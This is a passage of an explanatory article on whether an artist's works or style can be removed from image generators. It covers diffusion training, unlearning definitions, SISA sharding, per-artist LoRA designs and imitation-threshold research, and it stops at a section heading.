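# Machine unlearning and artists: can a style or an artist's training data be removed from a generative model?

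## How does an image generator learn an artist's style?

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained AI model behave as if it had never learned certain material. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces its popularity to around 2016, when researchers and policymakers began discussing it as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. Models that generate text and pictures have since led people to propose using it for copyright and safety too. It matters to artists because image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney train on pictures from the web, including artworks, and can then produce new pictures in a named artist's style. Some artists want their works out of the training data, while others mainly want the imitation to stop. Because of how these models learn, a company could do either without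 doing the other.

Suppose an illustrator has put 300 works online, mostly ink drawings of harbour towns at dusk, each with a caption that includes the illustrator's name. A company collects the works and their captions, along with a great many other pictures, and trains an image generator on them all.

### Learning to remove noise

Most research on unlearning for artists concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove predicted noise step by step until a picture remains. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe them as "nothing more than image denoisers". In each training step, the software picks a picture, say the illustrator's drawing of fishing boats, and mixes random noise into it. Depending on how much noise is added, the boats may stay visible under a layer of grain or almost disappear. The model then predicts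 the noise from the noisy picture. The software compares this prediction with the noise it added and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) to reduce the error slightly.

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, developed the design behind Stable Diffusion, which saves computing power by working on a compressed version of each picture. Training lowers this quantity:

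$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here *z* is the compressed picture, *y* is its caption and τ(*y*) is the caption in numerical form. The added noise is ε, the noise level is *t*, and *z*ₜ is the compressed picture with that much noise mixed in. The formula for *z*ₜ is √*a*ₜ · *z* + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · ε, where *a*ₜ falls from 1 (a clean picture) to 0 (pure noise). The model's prediction of the noise is ε_θ, where θ is all its weights. The double bars and the square mean subtracting the prediction from the true noise, number by number, then squaring the differences and adding them up. 𝔼 is the average over pictures, captions, random noise and noise levels.

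A model learns style, though the formula has no term for it, because guessing the noise well requires a good guess about the picture underneath. A grey patch in a partly noised drawing could hide a smooth wash or fine hatching, and a model trained on many hatched drawings will make the smaller error. Training favors any regularity that improves the guess, whether it concerns boats, dusk light or the thickness of an ink line.

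### From a name to a look

The caption helps with the guess too. When heavy noise hides a drawing almost completely, the word "harbour" and the illustrator's name narrow down what it might have been. The text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns a prompt into the numbers that steer the image, splits the caption into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a list of numbers. Those numbers reach the picture through a mechanism called cross-attention:

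$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The model computes a "query" for every small region of the picture (the rows of *Q*), and a "key" and a "value" for every token of the text (the rows of *K* and *V*). Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for how relevant each token is to each region. Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the length of a query, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax function turns each region's scores into shares that add up to one. Each region then receives a blend of the tokens' values in those shares. Over many passes through the 300 drawings, training can adjust the weights that produce the queries, keys and values so that the illustrator's name shifts the prediction towards thin lines and dusk colours.

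In *The Cow of Rembrandt*, Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025) mapped which words in a prompt affected which parts of the picture. They gave Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models, 16,000 prompts that combined 80 subjects with 50 artists and movements. Subject words mostly affected the object, and style words mostly affected the background and texture, but the separation was far from complete. Rembrandt's name and the subject word overlapped in the areas they affected more than ordinary pairs of words did. A request for a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, produced a carrot with a woman beside it. The model associates an artist's name with whatever regularly accompanied it in training, which can include subjects as well as style.

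The association also has no single location. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the middle layers of the 16 cross-attention layers respond most to style words, according to *StyleProtect* (2025). Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied newer models made of a long series of similar blocks. They kept the artist's name in the prompt but gave selected blocks a neutral wording, then checked whether the style survived. In the model PixArt-α, doing this to four blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of the artists. Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about twelve. The experiment identifies the blocks where a name takes effect, but it doesn't change their weights, so it cannot show that the knowledge of Van Gogh's brushwork is stored only there.

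Image generators differ in how they combine text and image information. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) added a second text encoder in *SDXL*. FLUX, a more recent family of models, processes the text in a parallel branch, and in its Flux.1-Kontext version text and image tokens share one joint attention step, as *RegionRoute* (2026) describes. A method that edits cross-attention in an older model may therefore have no direct equivalent in a newer one.

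### Turning the prompt up

When a user types a prompt, Stable Diffusion amplifies its effect with a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the software drops some captions at random, so that one model learns to predict noise both with and without text. At every step of generation the model makes both predictions, and the system combines them:

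$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

The letter *c* stands for the encoded prompt and *w* for the strength of guidance. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) uses an equivalent form that is easier to read. It starts with the prediction made without the prompt and adds a multiple of the difference that the prompt makes. The difference counts once when *w* = 0 and five times when *w* = 4. As *w* rises, pictures follow the prompt more closely and vary less. Raising *w* can therefore make a faint link between the illustrator's name and the drawings obvious.

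Guidance amplifies the whole prompt, however, and the artist's name is only part of it. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) compared images generated with and without an artist's name, keeping the rest of the prompt and the starting noise the same. For Stable Diffusion XL, the average similarity between the two versions was 0.57 with short prompts and 0.74 with long ones, so the name changed the image less in a long prompt. Names had a weaker effect throughout in PixArt-Σ, and often little or none in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, possibly because the developers had filtered the training data. The study used 110 of the names that Stable Diffusion users typed most often. Users presumably type names that work, so the name of an illustrator with only 300 drawings in a web-scale training set should have less effect.

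### Fine-tuning and LoRA

If prompting with an artist's name doesn't produce the style, a user can fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples with the same noise-prediction objective. One widely used method, DreamBooth, ties the look of the examples to a chosen token, often from as few as 20 works, according to *StyleGuard* (2025). People share the resulting models on sites such as CivitAI. Fine-tuning matters most for lesser-known artists because, as *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) points out, prompting with a name fails when the training data contain too few examples of a style.

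Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights and yields a second model as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised a cheaper way for language models, which the makers of image models took over. LoRA leaves each original table of weights *W*₀ frozen and learns only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, with *r* much smaller than *d* or *k*. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 and *r* = 4, the correction needs 8,000 numbers instead of a million. *B* starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training changes *B*. For the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file a user has to save from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

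Subtracting *BA* restores the original model, so a person can delete a LoRA trained on the 300 drawings like any other file, provided nobody else has kept a copy. Deleting it does not remove anything the underlying model learned from the drawings in its own training.

### Copies, memorised works and styles

People who say that a model "has" an artist's work may mean any of four things. The simplest is a stored copy, such as the image file of the fishing boats on the illustrator's website or its duplicate in the company's training set. The finished model runs without these files, and its weights could not hold copies of all the training images anyway. Stable Diffusion has 890 million weights. Carlini and colleagues put its training set at 160 million images, while *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, by Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, counts more than 2 billion in the first stage of training.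 Even the lower count leaves fewer than six weights per image.

A model can also memorise particular training works, meaning that it can reproduce them nearly exactly. Carlini and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 heavily duplicated training images, generated 500 pictures from each, and found near-copies of 107 training images among the 175 million results. Most of the originals occurred at least 100 times in the training set. They counted only near-copies of a single image, so a recognisable picture of Barack Obama that matched no particular photograph did not qualify. Somepalli and colleagues used a looser test, whether any object in a generated picture appears identically in a training image. About 1.88% of their random generations scored above the level at which they saw a good deal of copying, and they searched only 12 million of the training images, so the true share is probably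 higher. Carlini and colleagues say experts still dispute whether such near-copies mean that a model "contains" its training data.

Image generators can learn what their training pictures have in common before they start to copy them. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sets of 128 to 32,768 photographs of faces. The models produced good pictures after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. They began to copy after roughly 300 steps per photograph, so copying started later with larger sets. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces at first produced similar pictures, which shows that they had learned features common to faces. Only later did each model's pictures drift towards its own training set. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking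 (again) generalization* (2026) conjectures that most practical training sets are so large that copying would take longer than any reasonable training run.

A model is more likely to copy an image that appears many times in its training data. Somepalli and colleagues found that training images behind very close matches occurred 34 times on average, compared with about 12 for a random training image. If poster shops have reposted the fishing boats hundreds of times, that drawing is at some risk. A sketch that went online once is at much less risk, though Google's Imagen model did reproduce three images that had no duplicates. Small training sets also increase the risk. Models that Somepalli and colleagues trained on only 300 faces copied them blatantly. This suggests that a LoRA made from the 300 drawings is more likely to repeat one of them than the general model is, although the comparison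 is loose because the face models were trained from scratch.

A model that copies no images may still be influenced by its training data. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) found that models' intermediate predictions move relatively closer to the training data as training continues and models get larger, even when the models reproduce no single image.

A model can imitate the style associated with an artist's name without reproducing a memorised work. The prompt "a lighthouse in the style of" an illustrator may produce a lighthouse that the illustrator never drew, in a style that colleagues would recognise at once. Somepalli and colleagues saw both effects when they prompted a model with the titles and artists of famous paintings. Some results repeated the composition, while others copied only the style, which they note is typically not considered infringement.

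Users can also get a style without using the artist's name. They can describe it ("fine ink hatching, harbour at dusk, ochre windows"), which Su and colleagues think may work even in the recent models that barely respond to names. Or they can use textual inversion, which would still be available if a company blocked the illustrator's name. This technique keeps every weight fixed and searches for a new list of numbers, in effect an invented word, that best helps the model predict the noise in a few sample pictures. Pham and colleagues found that it works much worse for things the training data barely covered, which is fair evidence that it mostly finds a look the model can already produce.

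### Why there is no record to delete

A database keeps each row in a known place, where it can be deleted without changing the others, but Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can cleanly identify and remove the part of a model's weights that came from one training example. This is because each training step adjusts many weights slightly, usually for a batch of pictures at once, and every later step starts from the weights that the earlier steps left behind. Even if the company had logged every adjustment to which the 300 drawings contributed, subtracting those adjustments at the end would not give the model that training without the drawings would have produced, because all the later adjustments would have been different too. The same weights that help render the illustrator's hatching also help with engravings and comic books.

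Unlike the model, the training set works like a database. The company can search the captions for the illustrator's name, remove the 300 files and train a new model on the rest. Bogen and colleagues point out that this kind of removal works only on discrete pieces of data, before training, and cannot target a pattern that a model has drawn from many sources. Searching for the illustrator's name will not find all the pictures by other people from which the model also learned ink hatching and harbour light.

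## What does it mean for a model to unlearn something?

Researchers judge unlearning by comparing its result with a retrained model. If the company deletes the illustrator's 300 drawings and retrains from scratch, it gets the counterfactual model, the one it would have had if it had never used the drawings. Retraining a large image generator is very expensive, so most researchers look for cheaper ways to produce the same model or one close to it.

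### Subtracting an example

The first unlearning methods worked on much simpler models. In 2000, Cauwenberghs and Poggio's *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* described "unlearning" for support vector machines, which sort examples into two classes. Their algorithm adds training examples one at a time, adjusting the model after each so that it remains the best solution for all the examples so far. Every adjustment can be calculated exactly, so the algorithm can also run in reverse to remove an example. They wanted to estimate how well a classifier would handle new cases, not to address anyone's rights over data, so they removed each example and checked whether the model still classified it correctly.

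The term "machine unlearning" comes from Cao and Yang's 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They were concerned with privacy, security and annoyance to users. A member of their lab had lent a laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and kept getting news about the show even after deleting the search. Their method rewrites a learning algorithm so that it depends on the training data only through a few sums. Suppose a very simple model stores the average brightness of 1,000 drawings, and its developer has kept the total. The developer can subtract one drawing's brightness and divide by 999 to get exactly the average the model would have had without that drawing. For a program that detects malicious code, Cao and Yang cut the time to unlearn one example from over a day to less than a second.

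This doesn't work for neural networks, the kind of model behind image generators. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that the sums are only available when what an algorithm will calculate from the data is fixed before training starts. In a neural network, each training step depends on the steps before it, so there is no running total from which to subtract the fishing boats.

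### Exact unlearning

Without a subtraction, researchers needed another way to define success. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, began from an email in which the UK Biobank, a large collection of medical and genetic records, told researchers that some participants had withdrawn their data. Their definition, written here for a set of works, requires that

$$U(A(D),\, D,\, D_f) \;=_d\; A(D \setminus D_f)$$

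*D* is the training set, *D_f* is the part to remove (often called the "forget set"), and *D* \ *D_f* is the rest. *A* is the training procedure, and *U* is the unlearning procedure, which starts from the trained model and may also use the training data. The sign =_d means that both sides have the same probability distribution. An unlearning procedure that meets this condition is called exact.

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. The software starts from random weights and shuffles the pictures, so two training runs on the same data give two different models. Exact unlearning must produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that models with the same weights may have trained on different data, so nobody can establish exact unlearning just by looking at a finished model. The evidence has to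 come from the procedure, and it counts only if the company carried the procedure out correctly.

Retraining from scratch automatically meets the definition, which is why researchers call it the "gold standard". But it removes only the files on the list. If the list contains the illustrator's 300 files but not the poster shops' reposts, the company can retrain, meet the definition, and still have a model that was trained on the fishing boats.

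### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes a trained model so that it resembles the retrained one without being identical to it. One widely used measure of resemblance comes from Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, who adapted it from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much a result can depend on any one person's data. For every set *T* of possible models, they require

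$$P(\text{unlearned model in } T) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{retrained model in } T) + \delta$$

and the same with the two models swapped. The set *T* can be any group of models, such as all those that produce fine ink hatching when a prompt contains the illustrator's name. Suppose retraining without the drawings would yield such a model in 20% of runs. The parameter ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. If ε is 0.1, then *e*^ε is about 1.105, and the unlearning procedure may yield such a model in roughly 18.1% to 22.1% of runs. The parameter δ is a small extra allowance for cases where the ratio fails. A δ of 0.01 widens the range to between 17.2% and 23.1%. When both parameters are zero, the condition becomes exact unlearning, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes.

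Requiring the unlearned and retrained models to have nearly equal weights isn't enough, because a small difference can reveal that an example was used in training. Guo and colleagues show this with a small linear model in which each training example has its own weight. Every weight starts at zero and moves only if its example is in the training data. If an unlearning method shrinks one of these weights to 0.001, the model is almost the same as the retrained one, but anyone who can read the weights can tell that the example was there. The leftover is a trace, which means evidence that supposedly removed material still has an effect or was once present.

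Their own method makes one correction to the weights and hides the remaining error behind random noise, which must be added during the original training. The proof assumes a simple model whose training error has a single lowest point, so there is only one correct result. A neural network's training error has many low points. The error left after the correction can also grow in proportion to the number of removals, which matters for someone who wants 300 drawings removed. A few newer methods offer guarantees for neural networks. For example, *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes estimating the model that retraining would produce, then adding enough noise to cover the error in that estimate.

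A company could also satisfy the condition by doing nothing after a request, if it had trained the original model with differential privacy. This limits the effect of any single work, so the existing model is already close to one trained without that work. Guo and colleagues accept this in principle, but say that most such models lose much of their accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues don't count it as unlearning, because each work still has some effect on the model, and a model on which no work had any effect could not learn. The guarantee is also weaker for an artist's whole portfolio, because in the basic form of differential privacy the limit, ε, is multiplied by the number of works. An ε of 0.1 for one drawing becomes 30 for a portfolio of 300.

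Many unlearning methods that need little compute have no proven guarantee. Some raise the model's error on the works to be removed, for instance, while others continue training on everything else so that the old material might fade. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested how far such methods fall short. In each run they trained a model on a random half of a pool of data batches, unlearned that half, and then tried to tell from the resulting model which batches they had used. If the unlearning had been perfect, they could only have guessed. For the methods without proofs, their results implied that ε was often at least 50 or 60. Since *e*^50 is about 5 × 10²¹, a limit that loose allows almost any difference from a retrained model. For methods with proofs, the values were very small, consistent with the guarantees. The experiments used small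 photographs and Shakespeare's text, not image generators, and the auditors knew the starting weights and the order of the data, which an artist normally would not.

### The argument from cost

Defenders of approximate methods reply that exact unlearning is impractical. Ginart and colleagues note that large models can take weeks to train and use a lot of electricity, and Guo and colleagues add that a company might have to retrain its model every time someone withdraws an example. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* argues that a certified method finds a model similar to the retrained one with much less computation. Guo and colleagues also suggest that their own standard may be stricter than people need, since looser ones "may equally fulfill the data owner's expectation of removal".

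The argument against retraining after every request is convincing. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company could instead collect requests and retrain periodically, though it would still have to retrain the same model many times if thousands of people asked. If the company is about to train a new generator anyway, leaving out the 300 drawings costs little more than finding them, although the old model may stay in use.

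This defence is weaker for image generators because, according to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all the approximate methods with proofs were made for classifiers and similar models and don't carry over directly. A company that edits a finished image generator to save money will therefore usually rely on a method without a guarantee. Whether that is good enough depends on what the artist expects. An illustrator who wants the imitations to stop may not care how close the edited model's weights are to those of a retrained model, but one who objects to their work being used without consent probably does.

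### SISA: retraining only one part

Another way to save money is to organise the original training so that exact removal becomes cheap. Bourtoule and colleagues call their version SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works as follows:

1. The company divides the training set into separate parts, called shards, with each picture in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training, so a picture can affect only the model for its own shard.
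3. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices. It trains on the first slice and saves the weights, then continues on the first two slices and saves again, and so on.
4. When someone uses the system, all the models answer, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combines their answers.
5. When someone withdraws a picture, the company goes back to the weights it saved just before that picture's slice, deletes the picture and repeats the training from there. The other models stay as they are.

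Suppose the company has 20 million pictures in 20 shards of a million each, and all 300 drawings are in shard 7. It retrains one model on the shard's other 999,700 pictures, which is a twentieth of the work of retraining everything. Slices can reduce this further. If the shard has 50 slices and all the drawings are in the fortieth, the company repeats only the last 11 stages. If every stage makes the same number of passes over its data, that is about 39% of the shard's training and 2% of the whole.

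If the company distributed its pictures at random, however, each shard has about 15 of the drawings. The chance that even one of the 20 shards has none is about four in a million, so the company will almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. The slices hardly help, because with 15 drawings scattered over 50 slices, the earliest is on average in about the fourth, and starting there saves less than 1% of the work. Exact removal then takes almost as much computation as ordinary retraining. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists simultaneous requests that affect several shards among SISA's main limitations.

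With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues processed 8 unlearning requests 4.63 times as fast as retraining on a set of shopping records, and 18 requests 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, they processed 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting from models already trained on other data recovered most of that loss. Splitting the data into shards stopped saving time once there were about three times as many requests as shards.

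The company could sort the pictures by artist, so that each portfolio stays in one shard. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a related idea, placing data that people are likely to withdraw where retraining will be quickest. But the reposts, filed under the names of the poster shops, would still end up in other shards. If one artist from every shard withdrew in the same month, the company would again have to retrain everything.

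SISA also needs a different way of combining outputs for image generators. Classifiers can vote on whether a photograph shows a cat, but voting can't combine several different pictures into one. For models that generate database records, *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had each model produce some records and put them all in one table, but this doesn't help a user who wants a single picture. Other researchers have averaged the weights of models trained on separate shards, or used coded ensembles, which drop every model that saw an artist's works.

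### Sony's version: one LoRA per artist

In November 2026, a group from Sony, the Japanese research institute RIKEN and the University of Tokyo published a design made for image generators. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, keep a ready-made base model frozen and train a separate LoRA on each source, such as one artist's portfolio. When a prompt arrives, the system adds the LoRAs to the base model in proportions that depend on the prompt:

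$$\theta_S = \theta_0 + \sum_{g \in S} w_g(c)\, \Delta\theta_g$$

Here θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, Δθ_g for the LoRA of source *g*, and *S* for the set of available sources. The proportion *w*_g(*c*) represents how strongly the system uses source *g* for prompt *c*.

The hard part is choosing the proportions. If every LoRA gets an equal share, the relevant ones become too weak to notice. A selection program trained on all the sources would choose better, but it would still carry the influence of an artist who later withdrew. Murata and colleagues therefore store some information about each source's captions with its LoRA, and use it to score how well the prompt as a whole, each word and each pair of neighbouring words fit that source. For each piece of the prompt, a source gets the share

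$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{the source's own score}}{b + \text{the scores of all available sources added together}}$$

where *b* is a constant that reserves some room for the base model alone. The source's final proportion is the largest share it receives for any piece of the prompt.

Suppose the word "harbour" gives the illustrator a score of 6, another painter of harbours a score of 3 and everyone else zero, with *b* equal to 1. The illustrator's share is 0.6 and the painter's is 0.3. When the illustrator withdraws, the company deletes the illustrator's LoRA and its caption information, and the system recalculates the shares, which raises the painter's to 0.75. If the system had kept the old shares, the painter would have stayed at 0.3, and the pictures would have differed from those of a system built without the illustrator.

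Removal is exact if the design meets three conditions:

- The shared settings, including the base model, are the same whichever sources are present.
- The company builds each LoRA, and everything stored with it, from that source's data alone.
- The system generates pictures using only the components that are present and a fixed rule for combining them.

After a removal, the remaining components are the same as in a system that never had the withdrawn source, so combining them by the same rule with the same random numbers gives the same picture. This is a stronger guarantee than producing the same distribution of pictures. In a test of seven ways of combining the LoRAs, the pictures matched bit for bit in all 72 removals for each method. The test reused the stored LoRAs of the remaining sources without retraining them, so it checked only the recombination. Exactness also depends on the company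 having kept the sources separate during training.

The experiments used Stable Diffusion XL and nine invented sources (four "virtual artists" and five characters). The main test prompts named a character in a setting that two of the artists had covered, without naming an artist, so a good picture needed both the character and a suitable style. The best version produced both in 64% of images. Other exact ways of combining the same LoRAs reached at most 26%, and a single LoRA trained on all nine sources reached 21%, so exactness didn't reduce quality here. The style test was lenient, since the base model alone passed it 29% of the time. A second AI model judged whether the character was right.

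Murata and colleagues also trained near-duplicates of two of the characters as separate sources. When they removed one of a pair, the character appeared in the pictures about as often as before, and it disappeared only when they removed both. The illustrator could have the same problem, even after the system removed their own LoRA exactly, if another contributor had uploaded the reposts or had a very similar portfolio.

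Each source takes up 186 megabytes, so 10,000 artists would need nearly two terabytes. A company could manage that, but the largest test had only 19 sources. The more serious limit for artists is that the design works only in systems built this way from the start. It cannot fix a model already trained on everyone's work together, and it doesn't remove what the base model learned in its own training. Murata and colleagues name portfolios from consenting artists as the natural next step.

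### Removing data and suppressing outputs

So far, "unlearning" has meant removing the influence of training data from a model. Since generative models arrived, people have also used the word to mean stopping a model from producing certain things. Bogen and colleagues call the first goal removal and the second output suppression, and argue that neither can substitute for the other. They avoid the term "exact unlearning" because it suggests that a method can perfectly remove anything.

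Output suppression can change the model, for example through further training that steers it away from a style. It can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter that rejects certain prompts or checks each picture before the user sees it. Either way, the drawings have already shaped the weights, and what the model learned from them may still affect other pictures or appear in response to an unusual prompt. A filter may also require the company to keep what the artist wants removed. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him, and it probably learned to do so from pictures of him. A filter for the illustrator's style would likewise need examples of that style.

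Removal doesn't guarantee that the outputs will change, because a model can combine what it learned from other material. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let people share a work under stated conditions. Its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs, some of them from Disney World. When prompted with "Mickey Mouse", the model produced a recognisable image of the character. Users can also supply the missing information by describing it in the prompt.

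A company could delete more data, but someone has to decide where to stop. Bogen and colleagues suggest that to keep a model from drawing Spiderman, a company might delete the official images, then photographs of people in Halloween costumes, and eventually everything to do with comic books, spiders, or the colours red and blue. By then the model would have lost a great deal that nobody meant to remove. The illustrator's list could likewise contain only the 300 files, or also the reposts, photographs of the prints on people's walls, and harbour scenes by former students. Each list leads to a different counterfactual model, and retraining on the remaining data would count as exact unlearning in each case.

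## If every work by an artist were removed, would the style disappear?

A company could answer this for the illustrator by training its image generator once with the 300 drawings and once without them, then giving both models the same prompts. Because this is so expensive, researchers have looked for cheaper evidence, and their two main findings seem to conflict. Stable Diffusion models start to imitate artists only when the training data contain a hundred or more of their works, which suggests that removing the works would end the imitation. But when researchers built models that let them remove any one artist, doing so barely changed the pictures if the training set was large, which suggests that removal would make no difference.

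### How many works it takes

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) define the "imitation threshold" as the smallest number of training images from which a model can recognisably imitate a style or a face. To measure it directly for one artist, they would have to train models on different numbers of the artist's works and see how many it takes for the style to appear. By halving the range each time, they could search up to 100,000 works with about 17 models, which they estimate would cost $10 million.

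They compared different artists in finished models instead. If a model can imitate artists with 500 works in its training data but not artists with 50, the threshold probably lies somewhere in between. They used three versions of Stable Diffusion and four sets of 400 names: classical artists, modern artists, celebrities and politicians. For each artist, they did the following:

1. They searched the captions of the training data for the artist's name. They discarded pictures that were not artworks, and artworks whose style didn't match the artist's works on WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art. The rest gave them the artist's count.
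2. They generated 1,000 pictures, 200 from each of five prompts such as "A painting in the style of" the artist.
3. They used a separate model, made for comparing artistic styles, to score how closely these pictures resembled the artist's works in the training data.

They then sorted the artists by count and used a standard statistical method to find the first point at which the average score jumped.

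| Model | Image-caption pairs in training data | Threshold, classical artists | Threshold, modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 112 works | 198 works |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 112 works | 198 works |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 185 works | 241 works |

For faces, the thresholds were between 234 and 527 images. Verma and colleagues summarise all their results as a range of 200 to 600 and conclude that models cannot imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times. But their thresholds for classical artists are below 200, so the conclusion may not hold for an artist with 150 works.

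To check the scores, an art expert rated generated pictures for 20 styles, half of them below the threshold. The expert's judgement of whether the model had imitated the style agreed with the threshold in 95% of cases. This is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion of a small sample.

The comparison can replace the $10 million experiment only if three assumptions hold: artists with the same number of works are equally easy to imitate, nothing else that affects imitation varies with the number of works, and every work contributes equally. Verma and colleagues tested the first on artists whose counts differed by fewer than ten. The average difference in their scores was close to zero, but positive and negative differences can cancel out, so individual artists may still have differed a good deal. The second assumption is also doubtful. Verma and colleagues say that image resolution, variety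 and caption accuracy may also affect imitation, and famous artists probably have an advantage in all of these as well as in number of works.

Some artists seemed to be exceptions. The models imitated Gustav Adolf Mossa well, although only 19 training images had his full name in their captions. Verma and colleagues found another 15,850 under "Mossa" alone. Wilhelm von Kaulbach had 81 images under his full name and 978 under "Von Kaulbach". Some of the extra captions may refer to other people, but a company that searched only for an artist's full name could miss most of the works.

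With 300 captioned drawings, the illustrator is slightly above all the thresholds for artists. If the company removed the drawings and no other caption contained the illustrator's name, the name should stop producing the style. If 250 reposts with the name in their captions remained, the count would still be above the highest threshold. But if all 250 showed the fishing boats, they would probably teach the model less than 250 different drawings would, despite the third assumption.

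### Removing one artist at a time

In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an article in *Nature Communications* on what they call attribution decay. They found that the more images a model trains on, the less any single source affects a particular picture it generates. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier preprint describing their method, defines a source as whatever they want to remove as a unit, such as one image, all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist.

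They built each generator as an ensemble, a group of models that work together. At every step of generation, each model predicts the noise and the system uses the average. The models train on different but overlapping parts of the data, and each source has a code that determines which models train on it. With four models, and every source in exactly two of them, there are six possible codes:

| Artist | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
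|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the illustrator) | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | yes | no | no | yes |
| D | no | yes | yes | no |
| E | no | yes | no | yes |
| F | no | no | yes | yes |

To remove the illustrator, the researchers switch off models 1 and 2. Models 3 and 4 never trained on the illustrator's drawings, but together they trained on the work of all five other artists. The same is true for any artist removed, because no two artists have the same pair of models. The researchers then generate the picture again from the same random noise and compare it with the original.

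Most of the ensembles in the preprint had 22 models. If each source is used to train 11 of them, there are 705,432 possible codes, so 22 training runs can replace hundreds of thousands. Like Sony's system with one LoRA per artist, this method allows exact removal only in a generator designed for it.

Dai and Gifford removed every source in turn and recorded the largest change that any removal caused. They call this the counterfactual radius of the picture:

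$$r(y) = \max_{s}\; d(y,\, y_{-s})$$

Here *y* is the original picture, *y*₋ₛ is the picture generated without source *s*, and *d* measures the difference between them. A large radius means at least one source made a visible difference. If the radius is close to zero, removing any single source would have left the picture almost the same. In an ensemble trained on handwritten digits in pure black and white, 14 of 3,731 generated digits stayed identical in every pixel whichever source was removed.

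According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The radius followed a power law, shrinking by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of images.

The ensemble itself might produce this pattern. In the example above, switching off models 1 and 2 leaves artist F in both remaining models and the other four artists in one each, so the removal also changes how much the other artists count. To check this, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models on small sets of handwritten digits and found the same decay without switching any off. The decay also persisted when they kept the removed share constant, so it does not just reflect one source being a smaller share of a larger set.

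The result depends somewhat on how one measures the difference between two pictures. In the preprint, the decline was statistically significant for pixel-by-pixel differences, but for only two of four measures meant to capture what a picture shows or how people see it. MIT reports that the finding held for four measures of similarity in the 2026 work.

The tests most relevant to artists removed everything by one person. The preprint lists three art collections: 1,336 images by 744 artists, 6,414 landscapes by 946 artists, and 50,000 works by 2,108 artists. Kaptur, a website about the image industry, describes two examples from the journal article. In the first, a model trained on the smallest collection produced a picture whose closest match was a fifteenth-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When Dai and Gifford removed everything by Campin, the picture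 changed substantially. In the second, they removed everything by the painter Thomas Jones from a model trained on the 50,000 works, and the picture stayed essentially the same.

### When a lookalike is not the cause

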